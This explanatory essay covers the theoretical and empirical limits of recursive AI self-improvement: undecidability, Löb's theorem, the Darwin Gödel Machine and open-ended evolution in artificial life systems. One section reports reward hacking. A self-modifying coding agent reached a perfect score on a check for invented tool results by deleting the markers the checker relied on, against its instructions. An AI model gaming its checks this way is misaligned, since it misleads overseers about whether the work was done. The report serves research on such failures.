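No tester can always determine whether a program plays perfect noughts and crosses. Suppose one could. For any program q, we could write a new program that runs q, ignores the result and then plays perfectly. If q runs forever, the new program never makes a move, so it plays perfectly only if q stops. We could therefore use the tester to determine whether any program stops, which is the halting problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

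The trick depends on letting the player think for an unlimited time. If the player must make each move within a second, a tester can try all of the few thousand positions. Capability always means what a system can do with stated resources, so a builder can measure it over a finite list of tasks. A builder also doesn't have to judge arbitrary programs. It can choose designs that it understands, just as a programmer can prove that a particular sorting program works although no method does this for all programs. Rice's theorem rules out only a test that must work on every program. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who proposed the introspection threshold, prove that improvement is undecidable in general, and the same qualifications apply to their result.

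Yampolskiy accepts that a system can avoid Rice's theorem by designing its candidate successors, but he adds that nobody knows how to test intelligence above the tester's own level. Judging skill above the tester's own is easy in some fields, such as chess, where a weak player can see which of two grandmasters won. It is hard where no outside check exists and the tester has to understand an answer to grade it.

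### Löb's theorem

A builder that has proved things about a successor's code faces another limit, Löb's theorem, if the successor also reasons by proof. The German mathematician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot show that its own proof of a statement would be reliable unless it can already prove the statement.

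The proof uses Gödel's method of constructing a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "If T proves S, then φ is true." Now assume that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", and reason inside T:

1. Suppose T proves S. Proofs can be checked mechanically, so T also proves that it proves S.
2. From S and "T proves S", φ follows. So T proves φ.
3. By the assumption, φ is therefore true.
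4. These steps establish that if T proves S, then φ is true. But that is S, so T has now proved S.
5. Since T proves S, and S makes φ follow from this, T proves φ.

If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, under which a theory that can prove its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1.

Suppose a builder reasons with the formal system T, and its successor also uses T and acts only after proving that the action is safe. To prove in advance that everything the successor does will be safe, the builder needs to prove, for every action, that if T proves the action safe, it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

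The obstacle seems to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine can't prove in general that whatever its searcher proves is true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) likewise argues that any machine considering a change to its own source code cannot even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound.

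### A ladder of stronger theories

A builder can still produce a successor that proves more than it can. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic and write Con(T₀) for the statement that T₀ is consistent. Then define

- T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀)
- T₂ = T₁ + Con(T₁)

and so on. Each theory proves everything that the one before it proves, and also that the one before it is consistent. If the axioms of T₀ are true, then so are those of every theory in the series, but none of them can prove its own consistency.

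A machine that reasons with T₀ can build one that reasons with a stronger theory, T₁, by adding the axiom Con(T₀), which says that T₀ is consistent. That machine can build one that uses T₂ in the same way, and so on. The first machine can't prove Con(T₀), but this doesn't prevent a line of ever stronger provers. The machine could instead have added the axiom "T₀ is inconsistent". If T₀ is consistent, this axiom is false, but the resulting theory still proves more than T₀ and never leads to a contradiction, so searching for contradictions would not reveal the mistake. People prefer Con(T₀) because they believe the axioms of arithmetic, and this belief doesn't come from a proof in T₀.

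A machine that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses the weaker theory T₀, at least for claims that something never happens. Suppose T₀ proved that a program never crashes, and the program then crashed. T₀ could also prove the crash by following the run step by step, so T₀ would be inconsistent. But T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent. A machine that starts with T₁₀₀ could therefore approve a line of 100 successors, each using a slightly weaker theory than its parent.

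This line of successors eventually ends, but Chalmers's argument for superintelligence requires only about a hundred large steps. Losing the axioms would also matter little in practice, because engineering rarely depends on whether a theory such as T₅₇ is consistent. The successors could become faster and better at finding proofs even as they became able to prove fewer statements in principle.

### Ways round Löb's theorem

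Builders can restrict what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the new agent think but not act, so that the original agent decides on each action. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean barring changes to some parts of its code. The builder then never needs a general proof that the successor is right, because it checks each conclusion separately. But the protected part cannot improve, and the original agent may become a bottleneck.

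The same work also proposes a logic that replaces provability with a notion of what an agent may reasonably assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the problem to three common assumptions about belief: that an agent believes the consequences of its beliefs, that it believes it holds those beliefs, and that it believes whatever the logic proves. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief combine these assumptions and become inconsistent once they also allow self-referential sentences. The paper offers two logics that avoid the contradiction and, it claims, still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge.

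Another idea is to give up certainty. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a hypothetical estimator that weighs arguments and revises its estimates instead of proving theorems. If it found an argument that a good argument for some claim exists, it could become more confident in the claim before seeing the good argument itself. Such an estimator might be able to trust itself, because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to it, but nobody yet knows in detail how it would work.

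For many improvements, the problem doesn't arise, because the builder doesn't have to prove anything about what anyone can prove. If a new piece of code multiplies tables of numbers faster, for example, the builder only has to prove that it gives the same products as the old code.

Löb's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee about a successor, but it doesn't rule out building a better one. Human mathematicians have made progress without proving that their own reasoning is sound. The theorem matters most to someone who wants certainty that a long line of successors will keep the original goal.

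### What self-modification cannot compute

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that a system can't escape the limits of computability by rewriting itself. Suppose an agent rewrites itself by following a program that can consult some resource, such as a database. Any yes-or-no problem that its successors can solve could also be solved by some fixed program with the same resource, even if the agent rewrites the part that does the rewriting. This is because one fixed program can simulate the whole history, including all the changes. So no line of computable successors can solve Turing's halting problem unless something outside it supplies the answers.

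This impossibility hardly limits capability, because membership in the set doesn't depend on how much time or memory a program uses. The set includes both a program that tries every possible answer and the best algorithm anyone will ever find. Successors could therefore improve enormously without leaving the set, and Lu says the theorem does not limit practical improvement.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

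Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine, which they presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, is a coding agent that edits its own harness. Its language models stay frozen, so any gain comes from using the same models better. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them completely. The system then repeated a cycle:

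1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of one of the parent's failures and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

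The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few working offspring. Under the paper's formula, an agent that solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has nine working offspring is about as likely to be chosen as one that solves 20 per cent and has none. This keeps the search from concentrating on a single line of descent.

After 80 cycles over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The system had made its file editor more precise and begun attempting a task several times, with a model choosing the best result. Two of the changes that led to the best agent on SWE-bench temporarily lowered the score.

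The Polyglot figures came from the same 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent of tasks, compared with 38 per cent of those 50, while the original agent's score hardly changed. Almost a third of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the small set, as expected when agents are selected using an imperfect measure.

### How much of the gain was recursive

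The researchers also ran versions of the system without some of its parts:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made all the changes, the system still achieved about three fifths of the gain. The remaining 10 or 11 points are the evidence that better agents are also better at improving agents, which recursive self-improvement requires. Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change made all later ones harder. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not luck.

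Some of the improvements carried over to other models. The harness that the system developed for SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19 to 59.5 per cent, but the one it developed on Polyglot raised the same model's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. The researchers describe both results as evidence of generality, but the Polyglot gain is too small to be strong evidence.

The Darwin Gödel Machine supports the possibility premise for harnesses and gives some support to repetition. It is weak evidence about autonomy, because people supplied the models, the benchmarks, the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the system could not change any of them. The researchers accept that the frozen model limits how much the system can improve. They suggest that a later version might rewrite its own training code, but they did not try this.

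### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In a separate experiment, the researchers had the system work on a different problem, which was that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out the results of a test it had never run. The harness added special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points from a maximum score of 2.

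One agent scored 1.67 by detecting invented results and removing them. Another reached 2.0 after only two changes without solving the problem. It removed the markers, against its instructions, so the checking program had nothing to detect. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see it.

This can happen without the language model intending to cheat. If removing the markers raises the score more easily than fixing the problem, a search that keeps high scores will tend to find that trick. The researchers caught it by reading the code, which is practical for an agent two changes away from the original but would be much harder for one that had rewritten most of its code over thousands of cycles.

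In the main experiment, the o1 model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests for each failed task, so it could have suggested building the answers into the agent. The researchers inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that it often fails. The measures that earlier systems used to choose which agents to modify had correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44 with how well those agents' descendants performed.

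Their system, named after the biologist Julian Huxley, therefore scores an agent by the share of attempted tasks that it and all its descendants have passed. Suppose each agent tries 60 tasks. Agent A passes 30, but its two offspring pass 10 and 8, so the family's score is 48 out of 180, or 27 per cent. Agent B passes 20, but its offspring pass 30 and 34, so its family scores 47 per cent. The Darwin machine would tend to select A as a parent, whereas the Huxley machine selects B. The correlation between this measure and long-term success was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot.

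The best agent scored 56.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, against 53.3 per cent for the Darwin machine in the same comparison, and the search used less than half as much processor time. The difference in scores is small, so the reduction in processor time is the stronger result.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with access to the true long-term value of each family could do whatever a Gödel machine would do. But they assume that proofs use no resources, that only the final agent matters and that failed trials do no lasting harm. These assumptions remove most of what made Schmidhuber's problem difficult. The real system can only estimate each family's value from past descendants, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

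*Hyperagents* (2026) addresses a different weakness of the Darwin machine, which could not improve the human-written procedure that turns an agent's failures into instructions for the next change. The new version lets agents edit that procedure too, so the system can also work on tasks other than programming, where doing the task well may not make an agent better at rewriting code.

### What testing gives up

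Lu gives a small example of how tests can mislead. An agent has to learn a hidden rule about the last three binary digits of a number. The true rule is "answer 1 if exactly one of the last two digits is 1". A different rule is "give the third digit from the end". Both rules give 0, 1 and 1 for 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary), so an agent that has learned the wrong rule passes all three tests. It would fail on 1 (001), where the true rule gives 1 and the wrong rule gives 0. The third test added no information, because in this family of rules the answer for 6 follows from the answers for 3 and 5.

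If the agent instead asks about 1, 2 and 4, the three answers determine the rule for every number. Good tests can therefore give complete certainty, but only if the tester already knows what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no general procedure can produce a sufficient set of tests for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates.

In most cases, a tester has to rely on statistics rather than proof. If a successor passes 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million tasks takes about three million passes without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for tasks like those in the test. In one of Lu's experiments, agents stopped asking their teacher for answers once their own predictions had stabilized. In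 193 of 600 trials, they stopped with an error rate above the 2 per cent target.

Small risks also accumulate. If each generation has a 1 per cent chance of acquiring a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance that 100 generations acquire none is 37 per cent. Yampolskiy worries that such faults could eventually damage a system's ability to evaluate its successors. Unlike a benchmark score, which covers only the agent tested, a valid target theorem would also cover these later generations.

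Unlike proof, testing needs no axioms and can accept improvements that nobody can explain. Its mistakes can often be reversed too. Schmidhuber's machine runs only once and may overwrite itself, so a bad change could be permanent, which is a strong reason to require proof. The Darwin machine keeps every working ancestor, so a bad change that the tests catch wastes only some computing time. This protection fails if nobody notices the fault, or if the successor has already done damage that restoring an old version cannot undo.

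### When the test has to improve

A fixed benchmark eventually stops being useful. The Darwin machine never selects an agent with a perfect score as a parent, since the benchmark can't show any further improvement. Long before agents reach a perfect score, the remaining differences between their scores may be mostly luck. Further progress needs harder tests, and someone or something has to decide whether those tests measure the right thing.

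Chen and colleagues divide self-improvement into two kinds in their survey. "Bounded self-refinement" is improvement against a fixed outside evaluator, while in "open-ended" self-improvement the system also changes the standard by which it judges progress. Nearly all the papers they surveyed are about the bounded kind.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob and colleagues (2026) try to go further by letting agents and their evaluators evolve together. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain that the system works in limited periods so that agents still have a stable target as the evaluators change. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) calls the work preliminary and says longer searches are needed to find out how far it can go.

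Changing the evaluator makes progress harder to measure. If an agent scores 60 per cent on the old test and its successor scores 70 per cent on a new one, the successor may be better or the test may be easier. Keeping an archive of old agents makes them comparable, because the old agent can take the new test too. But scores could still rise for years on a test that no longer measured anything useful.

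Schmidhuber's design lets the machine replace its utility function only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the old one. A system that relies on tests could similarly accept a new evaluator only if agents chosen with its help also do better on the old tests. But this doesn't work once the old tests can no longer distinguish good agents from bad ones, which was the reason for replacing them. The system then needs evidence from outside the loop, such as whether the software its agents write works for the people who use it.

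## What open-ended evolution means and how it is measured

Life on Earth has evolved for more than 3.5 billion years without anyone setting it harder tests, and it still produces new forms. Artificial life researchers call such a process open-ended evolution, and their failure to reproduce it in software is a common reason for doubting that AI can keep improving itself. How much the failure matters depends on what "open-ended" means, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that the field still has no full consensus on a definition. The phrase has covered at least four things:

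- Endless novelty: the system always goes on to produce something it has not produced before.
- Endless growth of complexity: it keeps producing things that take more to describe.
- Endless adaptation: its members keep becoming better suited to their current surroundings.
- New kinds of entity: it produces new types of thing that can themselves evolve, as when single cells gave rise to animals.

Novelty, complexity and adaptation do not always occur together. A program that prints the whole numbers in order never repeats itself, but nothing in it adapts. A genome that gains useless random letters becomes more complex without becoming fitter. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (Sayama and Nehaniv, 2024) describes "evoloops", a variant of Langton's loop whose genes can change when loops collide. After the evoloops shrank to the smallest workable size, their genes kept evolving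 for a long time, so novelty continued without growth.

Populations can also keep adapting after they have stopped producing anything new. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley simulates parasites that do well when their 32-bit genes match their host's, and hosts that do well when the genes differ. Each side could keep adapting to the other forever, but there are only about 4.3 billion possible gene sequences, so eventually neither could produce a new one.

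### Counting what survives

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, devised a test that needs only a record of when each component of a system appeared and disappeared. A component might be a particular genetic sequence or a family of species. Each has a counter, called its activity, that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists, because useful innovations tend to last. The test uses three numbers:

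- Diversity is the number of components present.
- Mean activity is the sum of their counters divided by the diversity.
- New activity is the sum of only those counters that have just passed the level that luck could explain, also divided by the diversity.

Suppose three components have existed for 2, 10 and 60 steps, and the band for new activity runs from 8 to 12. The diversity is 3, the mean activity is 24 and the new activity is 10/3, or about 3.3.

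Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" beside each artificial system to find out what luck could explain. The shadow has the same mutation rate and the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but chance alone decides which members reproduce and which die. In one run, activities above about 210,000 steps were more common in the system than in its shadow, so they placed the band for new activity around that level. They also subtract the shadow's activity from the system's.

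They applied the test to Echo, a software world by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. For comparison, they used two databases of fossils from the Cambrian period onwards, one with 7,111 families of all kinds and the other with 3,358 families of marine animals. They sorted the results into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Examples |
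|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | All shadow runs; Echo with extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo with moderate mutation rates and frequent interactions |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo never reached class 3 at any setting they tried, and they suspected that no other artificial system of the time did either.

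A quantity counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far, divided by the elapsed time, does not shrink towards zero. It therefore has to grow at least in proportion to time. Suppose diversity grows with the square root of time, from 100 at step 10,000 to 1,000 at step 1,000,000. Diversity will eventually pass any level, but the ratio has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001 and will keep falling. The test therefore classes this growth as bounded, the same result it would give if diversity had reached a ceiling.

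### Passing the test without impressing anyone

The fossil record, unlike Echo, has no shadow run, so Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted. They also acknowledge that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which can make diversity seem to rise.

Some of the real rise may come from geography. Standish notes in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that the number of species in a region grows roughly as its area to the power 0.3. If a supercontinent breaks into six equal, isolated parts, each part keeps (1/6)^0.3, or about 58 per cent, of the original number. If each part has a separate set of species, the total is about 3.5 times the original. Standish calls this a rough estimate, but it would account for a significant part of the growth since the Permian, about 250 million years ago.

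Maley tried to pass the test with the simplest possible models. In one, parasites spread over a grid of 65,536 hosts whose 32-bit genes never change. The first parasite matches none of its host's bits, and a mutant can replace a neighbour if it matches the neighbour's host at least as well as the neighbour does. Maley stopped the model when half the grid was full and concluded that it showed unbounded activity, but he wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with it as open-ended evolution. A parasite in this model can match at most 32 bits.

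Channon's *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* rejects this pass because the model had less new activity than its shadow, and because Maley examined it only while the grid was filling. Maley had expected the new activity to overtake the shadow's in a longer run. He also thought the filling stage was the right one to compare with life on Earth, which still leaves most of the available sunlight unused.

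The evidence for open-ended evolution is stronger in Channon's own system, Geb. Up to 400 agents live on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, and their evolving neural networks control when they move, turn, fight and reproduce. In most runs, diversity stayed bounded, but mean activity kept rising and new activity continued. Channon also counts this pattern as class 3, and he called Geb the first autonomous artificial system to pass the test.

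Channon then looked for faults in the test. A single component that never disappears can make mean activity rise for ever. If one of ten components has lasted a million steps, it alone adds 100,000 to the mean. The shadow also drifts away from the system it should mirror. He therefore looked at the median as well and reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. Geb passed again, but he admitted that identifying its new behaviours was impossible in practice.

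The test can also miss rapid adaptation. When Maley let the hosts evolve too, each successful mutation soon led to a countermeasure, so few adaptations lasted long enough to stand out. The same would happen with AI models if a better successor replaced each one within months, because faster progress would leave each model less time to accumulate activity.

*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) still considers the classification the best method available, although researchers seldom use it. Recursive self-improvement depends on new components building on earlier ones, but the paper adds that the numbers do not measure whether this happens.

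### Surprising but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. The products might be organisms, aircraft designs or research papers. Let ℓ(t,T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

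- Novelty: if the observer stops learning at any point t, then for every later product there is a still later one that is harder to predict.
- Learnability: for any given product, seeing more of the earlier ones reduces the error.

The formula ℓ(t,T) = T − t satisfies both. An observer who has seen 10 products has an error of 10 for product 20 and 90 for product 100. After 50 products, the error for product 100 falls to 50. Hughes and colleagues compare the observer to a physics student who knows only Newtonian mechanics. The student would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but studying each theory helps with the next.

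Random noise fails the definition even though it is unpredictable. If the system repeatedly tosses a coin, an observer may first have to learn that the coin is fair. After that, the expected error is one bit for every toss, so later tosses are no harder to predict and the system fails the novelty condition. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels brings a new surprise with each switch, but it fails the learnability condition because the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one. The program that prints whole numbers fails the novelty condition, because an observer who has spotted the rule makes no more errors.

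Whether a system is open-ended in this sense depends on the observer. As AlphaZero trains, expert Go players keep meeting strategies they did not expect, and they can improve their own play by studying them, so the training is open-ended for them. The same training run is not open-ended for an oracle that knows perfect play and predicts how well each version of AlphaZero will do against it, because no version ever surprises the oracle. It is also not open-ended for an average player, because at some stage the strategies become too strange to learn from. Open-endedness in this sense does not measure how capable the system is.

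Hughes and colleagues also allow for open-endedness that lasts only a limited time. They give the example of AdA, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

### A finite machine must repeat itself

A closed, deterministic machine with finite memory cannot keep producing new states forever. A machine with n bits has 2^n possible states, and each state completely determines the next. Within 2^n steps the machine must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. A three-bit machine, for example, has eight states, so it must return to one of them by the eighth step.

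This is an impossibility result, but a machine of any useful size would take extremely long to reach the limit. A machine with n = 300 bits of memory, less than it takes to store this sentence, has about 2 × 10^90 states. At a billion billion steps a second, it could take about 5 × 10^54 times the age of the universe to go through them. Most machines would repeat much sooner. If the rule assigned each state a successor at random, the first repeat would typically come after about 2^150 steps, which at the same speed would still take about four billion times the age of the universe. So the finite number of states does not explain why an artificial world levels off after a few days.

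A machine that receives input from its surroundings can keep going without repeating itself after an isolated machine of the same size would have to repeat. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016) based a definition on this in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*. They call part of a larger system open-ended if it goes longer without repeating than an isolated system of its size could, and if no isolated system with a fixed rule could produce its sequence of states.

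They tested the definition on rows of three to seven on-off cells, with the family of 256 rules that Finzi and colleagues drew on. The rule could change at every step, in one of three ways. With seven cells, an isolated row must repeat within 2^7, or 128, steps. The share of runs that met the definition was:

| What changes the rule | Three cells | Seven cells |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (isolated row) | 0% | 0% |
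| The row's own state and an environment of equal size | 0.02% | 1.06% |
| An environment of eight cells alone | 42.47% | 0.70% |
| Random noise | 7.42% | 0.0005% |

Only the first of the three ways of changing the rule continued to work as the rows grew. For a row of seven cells, its success rate rose to 5.34 per cent when the environment was two and a half times as wide as the row, and fell to zero when the environment was half as wide as the row.

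Adams and colleagues conclude that open-ended evolution requires interaction with an environment, but this follows from their definition, which no isolated system can meet. The row of cells and its environment together also form a closed system. Its state is 22 bits, seven for the row, seven for the environment and eight for the current rule, so it must repeat within about 4.2 million steps. The environment therefore raises the limit on how long the row can go without repeating, but does not remove it. A sequence also need only be long and unusual to meet the definition, whether or not its patterns are useful.

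### Undecidability and the growth of complexity

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues assume infinitely many possible states, which avoids the problem of repetition. They first define a system as open-ended if its complexity always eventually exceeds any level it has reached. A program that just lists every possible text meets this definition when complexity is measured as Kolmogorov complexity. Their "strong" version therefore also requires that complexity never fall by much, and they use measures that give random texts a low value.

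One of these measures, sophistication, splits a short description of an object into a program that captures the object's structure and data that fill in the rest, and counts only the program's length. For a list of coin tosses, the program only has to print the data, so the sophistication is close to zero.

In this proof, a state is adapted if a short program can reconstruct the environment from it. Suppose an algorithm can compute when the first adapted state will occur, when the second will, and so on. That algorithm, the system's rule and starting state, and an adapted state's place in the sequence are then enough to describe the state. Only the place changes from one adapted state to the next, and it is a number that usually has no structure of its own. Almost all the structure is therefore in the algorithm, rule and starting state, so sophistication can hardly grow for infinitely many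 of the adapted states. The proof allows growth of about the logarithm of the logarithm of the place number, which is only about 7 bits when that number is 10^30.

A system whose sophistication keeps growing must therefore be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can compute when all its adapted states will occur. The theorem still allows such systems to exist, and the paper gives an example first proposed by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It also allows a predictable system to become very capable, as AlphaZero did by following a fixed program. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining a finite number of agents does not remove a related limit on algorithmic information, but that is not a limit on capability either.

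### How much of this self-improvement needs

Good's argument requires capability to rise over many generations, which is less than any of these kinds of endlessness requires. If each of a hundred successive systems were 10 per cent more capable than its maker on some suitable scale, the last would be almost 14,000 times as capable as the original. Improvement could then stop permanently, and the series would fail every definition that requires progress without end.

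A laboratory that replaces each model with a better one could also fail the tests for open-ended evolution. Its diversity would stay at one model, and no model would accumulate much activity, so it would be in class 2 at best under the 1998 classification, however large the gains. If the designs became too advanced for people to follow, the process would also stop being open-ended for human observers under the 2024 definition, even if capability kept rising.

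Hughes and colleagues argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, because it would have to keep making discoveries that are new to people. That is reasonable for a system expected to do science indefinitely. But a system could surpass people at a wide range of tasks after a limited period of discovery, so the argument does not show that reaching superhuman capability requires endless discovery.

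Novelty matters for the supply of problems because fixed tests eventually stop being useful. New problems must be too hard for the system to solve now but not too hard to learn from. AdA levelled off partly because its task space was not rich enough. For recursive self-improvement, the supply has to last only for the number of generations the argument covers.

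## Why artificial evolution levels off, and whether AI research should

Researchers have run evolution on computers since 1953, and it usually produces a burst of new forms and then levels off. Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* says that software worlds such as Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety of organisms at first but "ultimately peter out". About two decades later, *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) still reports that most such systems reach plateaus in complexity. Unless AI research shares whatever causes these plateaus, they are not a reason to expect self-improving AI to stall.

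### Barricelli's numbers

The scientist Nils Aall Barricelli was the first to run evolution on a computer. *From Idea to Reality* describes how he started on graph paper, with a row of squares that were either empty or held a small positive or negative whole number. At each step, a number n copied itself into the square n places away, in one direction if it was positive and in the other if it was negative. If two numbers were due to be copied into the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation.

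This world had reproduction, inheritance and mutation, but it soon settled into a stable state. Barricelli concluded that no matter how many mutations occurred, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". So he changed the rule so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number at a particular distance.

In 1953, Barricelli tried the new rule on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Some numbers formed groups that reproduced together. Some groups repaired damage to themselves, others lived as parasites, and over thousands of generations one dominant type replaced another. Barricelli made some of the successful types compete and concluded that evolution had improved their ability to survive.

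In 1959 and 1960, he tested whether the groups could learn a task. When two groups were about to copy numbers into the same square, a simple board game called Tac Tix now decided which one got it. A fixed rule translated 16 of a group's numbers into a strategy for the game. In several runs, the share of groups that played with some skill increased, but the results were inconsistent, and in one run a parasite disrupted its host's progress. The game and the translation rule never changed, so the groups could get better at Tac Tix but could not use those 16 numbers for anything else.

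### Tierra

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, wanted to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, the sudden appearance of many kinds of animal more than 500 million years ago. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes his software world, Tierra. He wrote an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and he placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Random errors changed the copies. When the memory was 80 per cent full, the system began to delete programs, usually older ones and those that made mistakes. The system did not score programs, so a program succeeded by leaving many copies.

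Programs in Tierra evolved several strategies that Ray had not designed. Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In one case, a change to a single bit made a program treat a marker in its middle as its end. Its offspring had only 45 instructions and lacked the copying routine. But programs could run each other's code, so the offspring used a neighbouring program's routine, and being short gave it an advantage. Resistant hosts evolved, and then parasites that overcame the resistance. Other programs took over the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves.

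In the runs with parasites, every program received the same amount of processor time, so shorter programs could copy themselves more often. Programs shrank until each run reached a size it could not get below, even with much more time. The smallest size was 22 instructions, while other runs stopped at 27 or 30. The 22-instruction program needed 146 steps to copy itself, compared with 839 for the ancestor's first copy. It was much simpler than the ancestor but far more capable at copying itself, the only task that mattered in Tierra. The runs that stopped at 30 had reached a program that small changes could no longer improve, although it was not the best possible one.

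Ray also ran versions in which program length did not affect the rate of copying. The longest run lasted 2.86 billion executed instructions. The programs stayed close to their original size for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to lengths of 400 to 800 instructions within another one or two million. Ray did not see these communities evolve much longer programs. Two communities died out after their programs had become about ten times as long while the mutation rate stayed the same. He suspected that the programs had become too long to copy accurately, the failure that Eigen's error threshold predicts.

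*Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* reports that when Standish measured the complexity of the programs in a run of this kind, they had grown longer but not more complex, and the extra length was mostly junk.

### Avida

Avida is a later system in which programs can also earn processor time by solving logic problems. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how a complex ability evolves. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else. A program earned extra processor time if it read 32-bit strings and output the correct result of one of nine logical functions.

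The hardest function, EQU, outputs a 1 in each position where two strings of bits match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The programs had only one logical instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU requires at least five NANDs in the right arrangement. The reward for a function doubled with each NAND it required, so each of the two easiest functions doubled a program's share of processor time, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

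The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Rewarded functions | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more programs, about 21.5 million different ones on average, against 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards. However, nothing preserved the simpler functions from which EQU evolved in the other populations. No single simpler function was essential, since for each one, some populations evolved EQU without it.

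Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent completely. EQU first appeared at the 111th step, counting only steps where an offspring differed from its parent. The program then had 60 instructions, 35 of which were each necessary for EQU. The mutation just before had disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, the program lost EQU. A search that accepted only improvements would have rejected this route. The Darwin Gödel Machine can follow similar routes because it keeps lower-scoring agents in an archive.

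Avida rewards no function more complex than EQU. The programs that dominated this population at the end could already perform all nine rewarded functions, so their descendants could improve only by copying themselves more efficiently.

### Evolving loops

Evoloops, the variant of Langton's loops that Hiroki Sayama published in 1999, evolved without random numbers or scores. Mutations came from collisions. Sayama and Nehaniv explain that badly damaged loops dissolved and left space for others, while loops that survived and reproduced better became more common.

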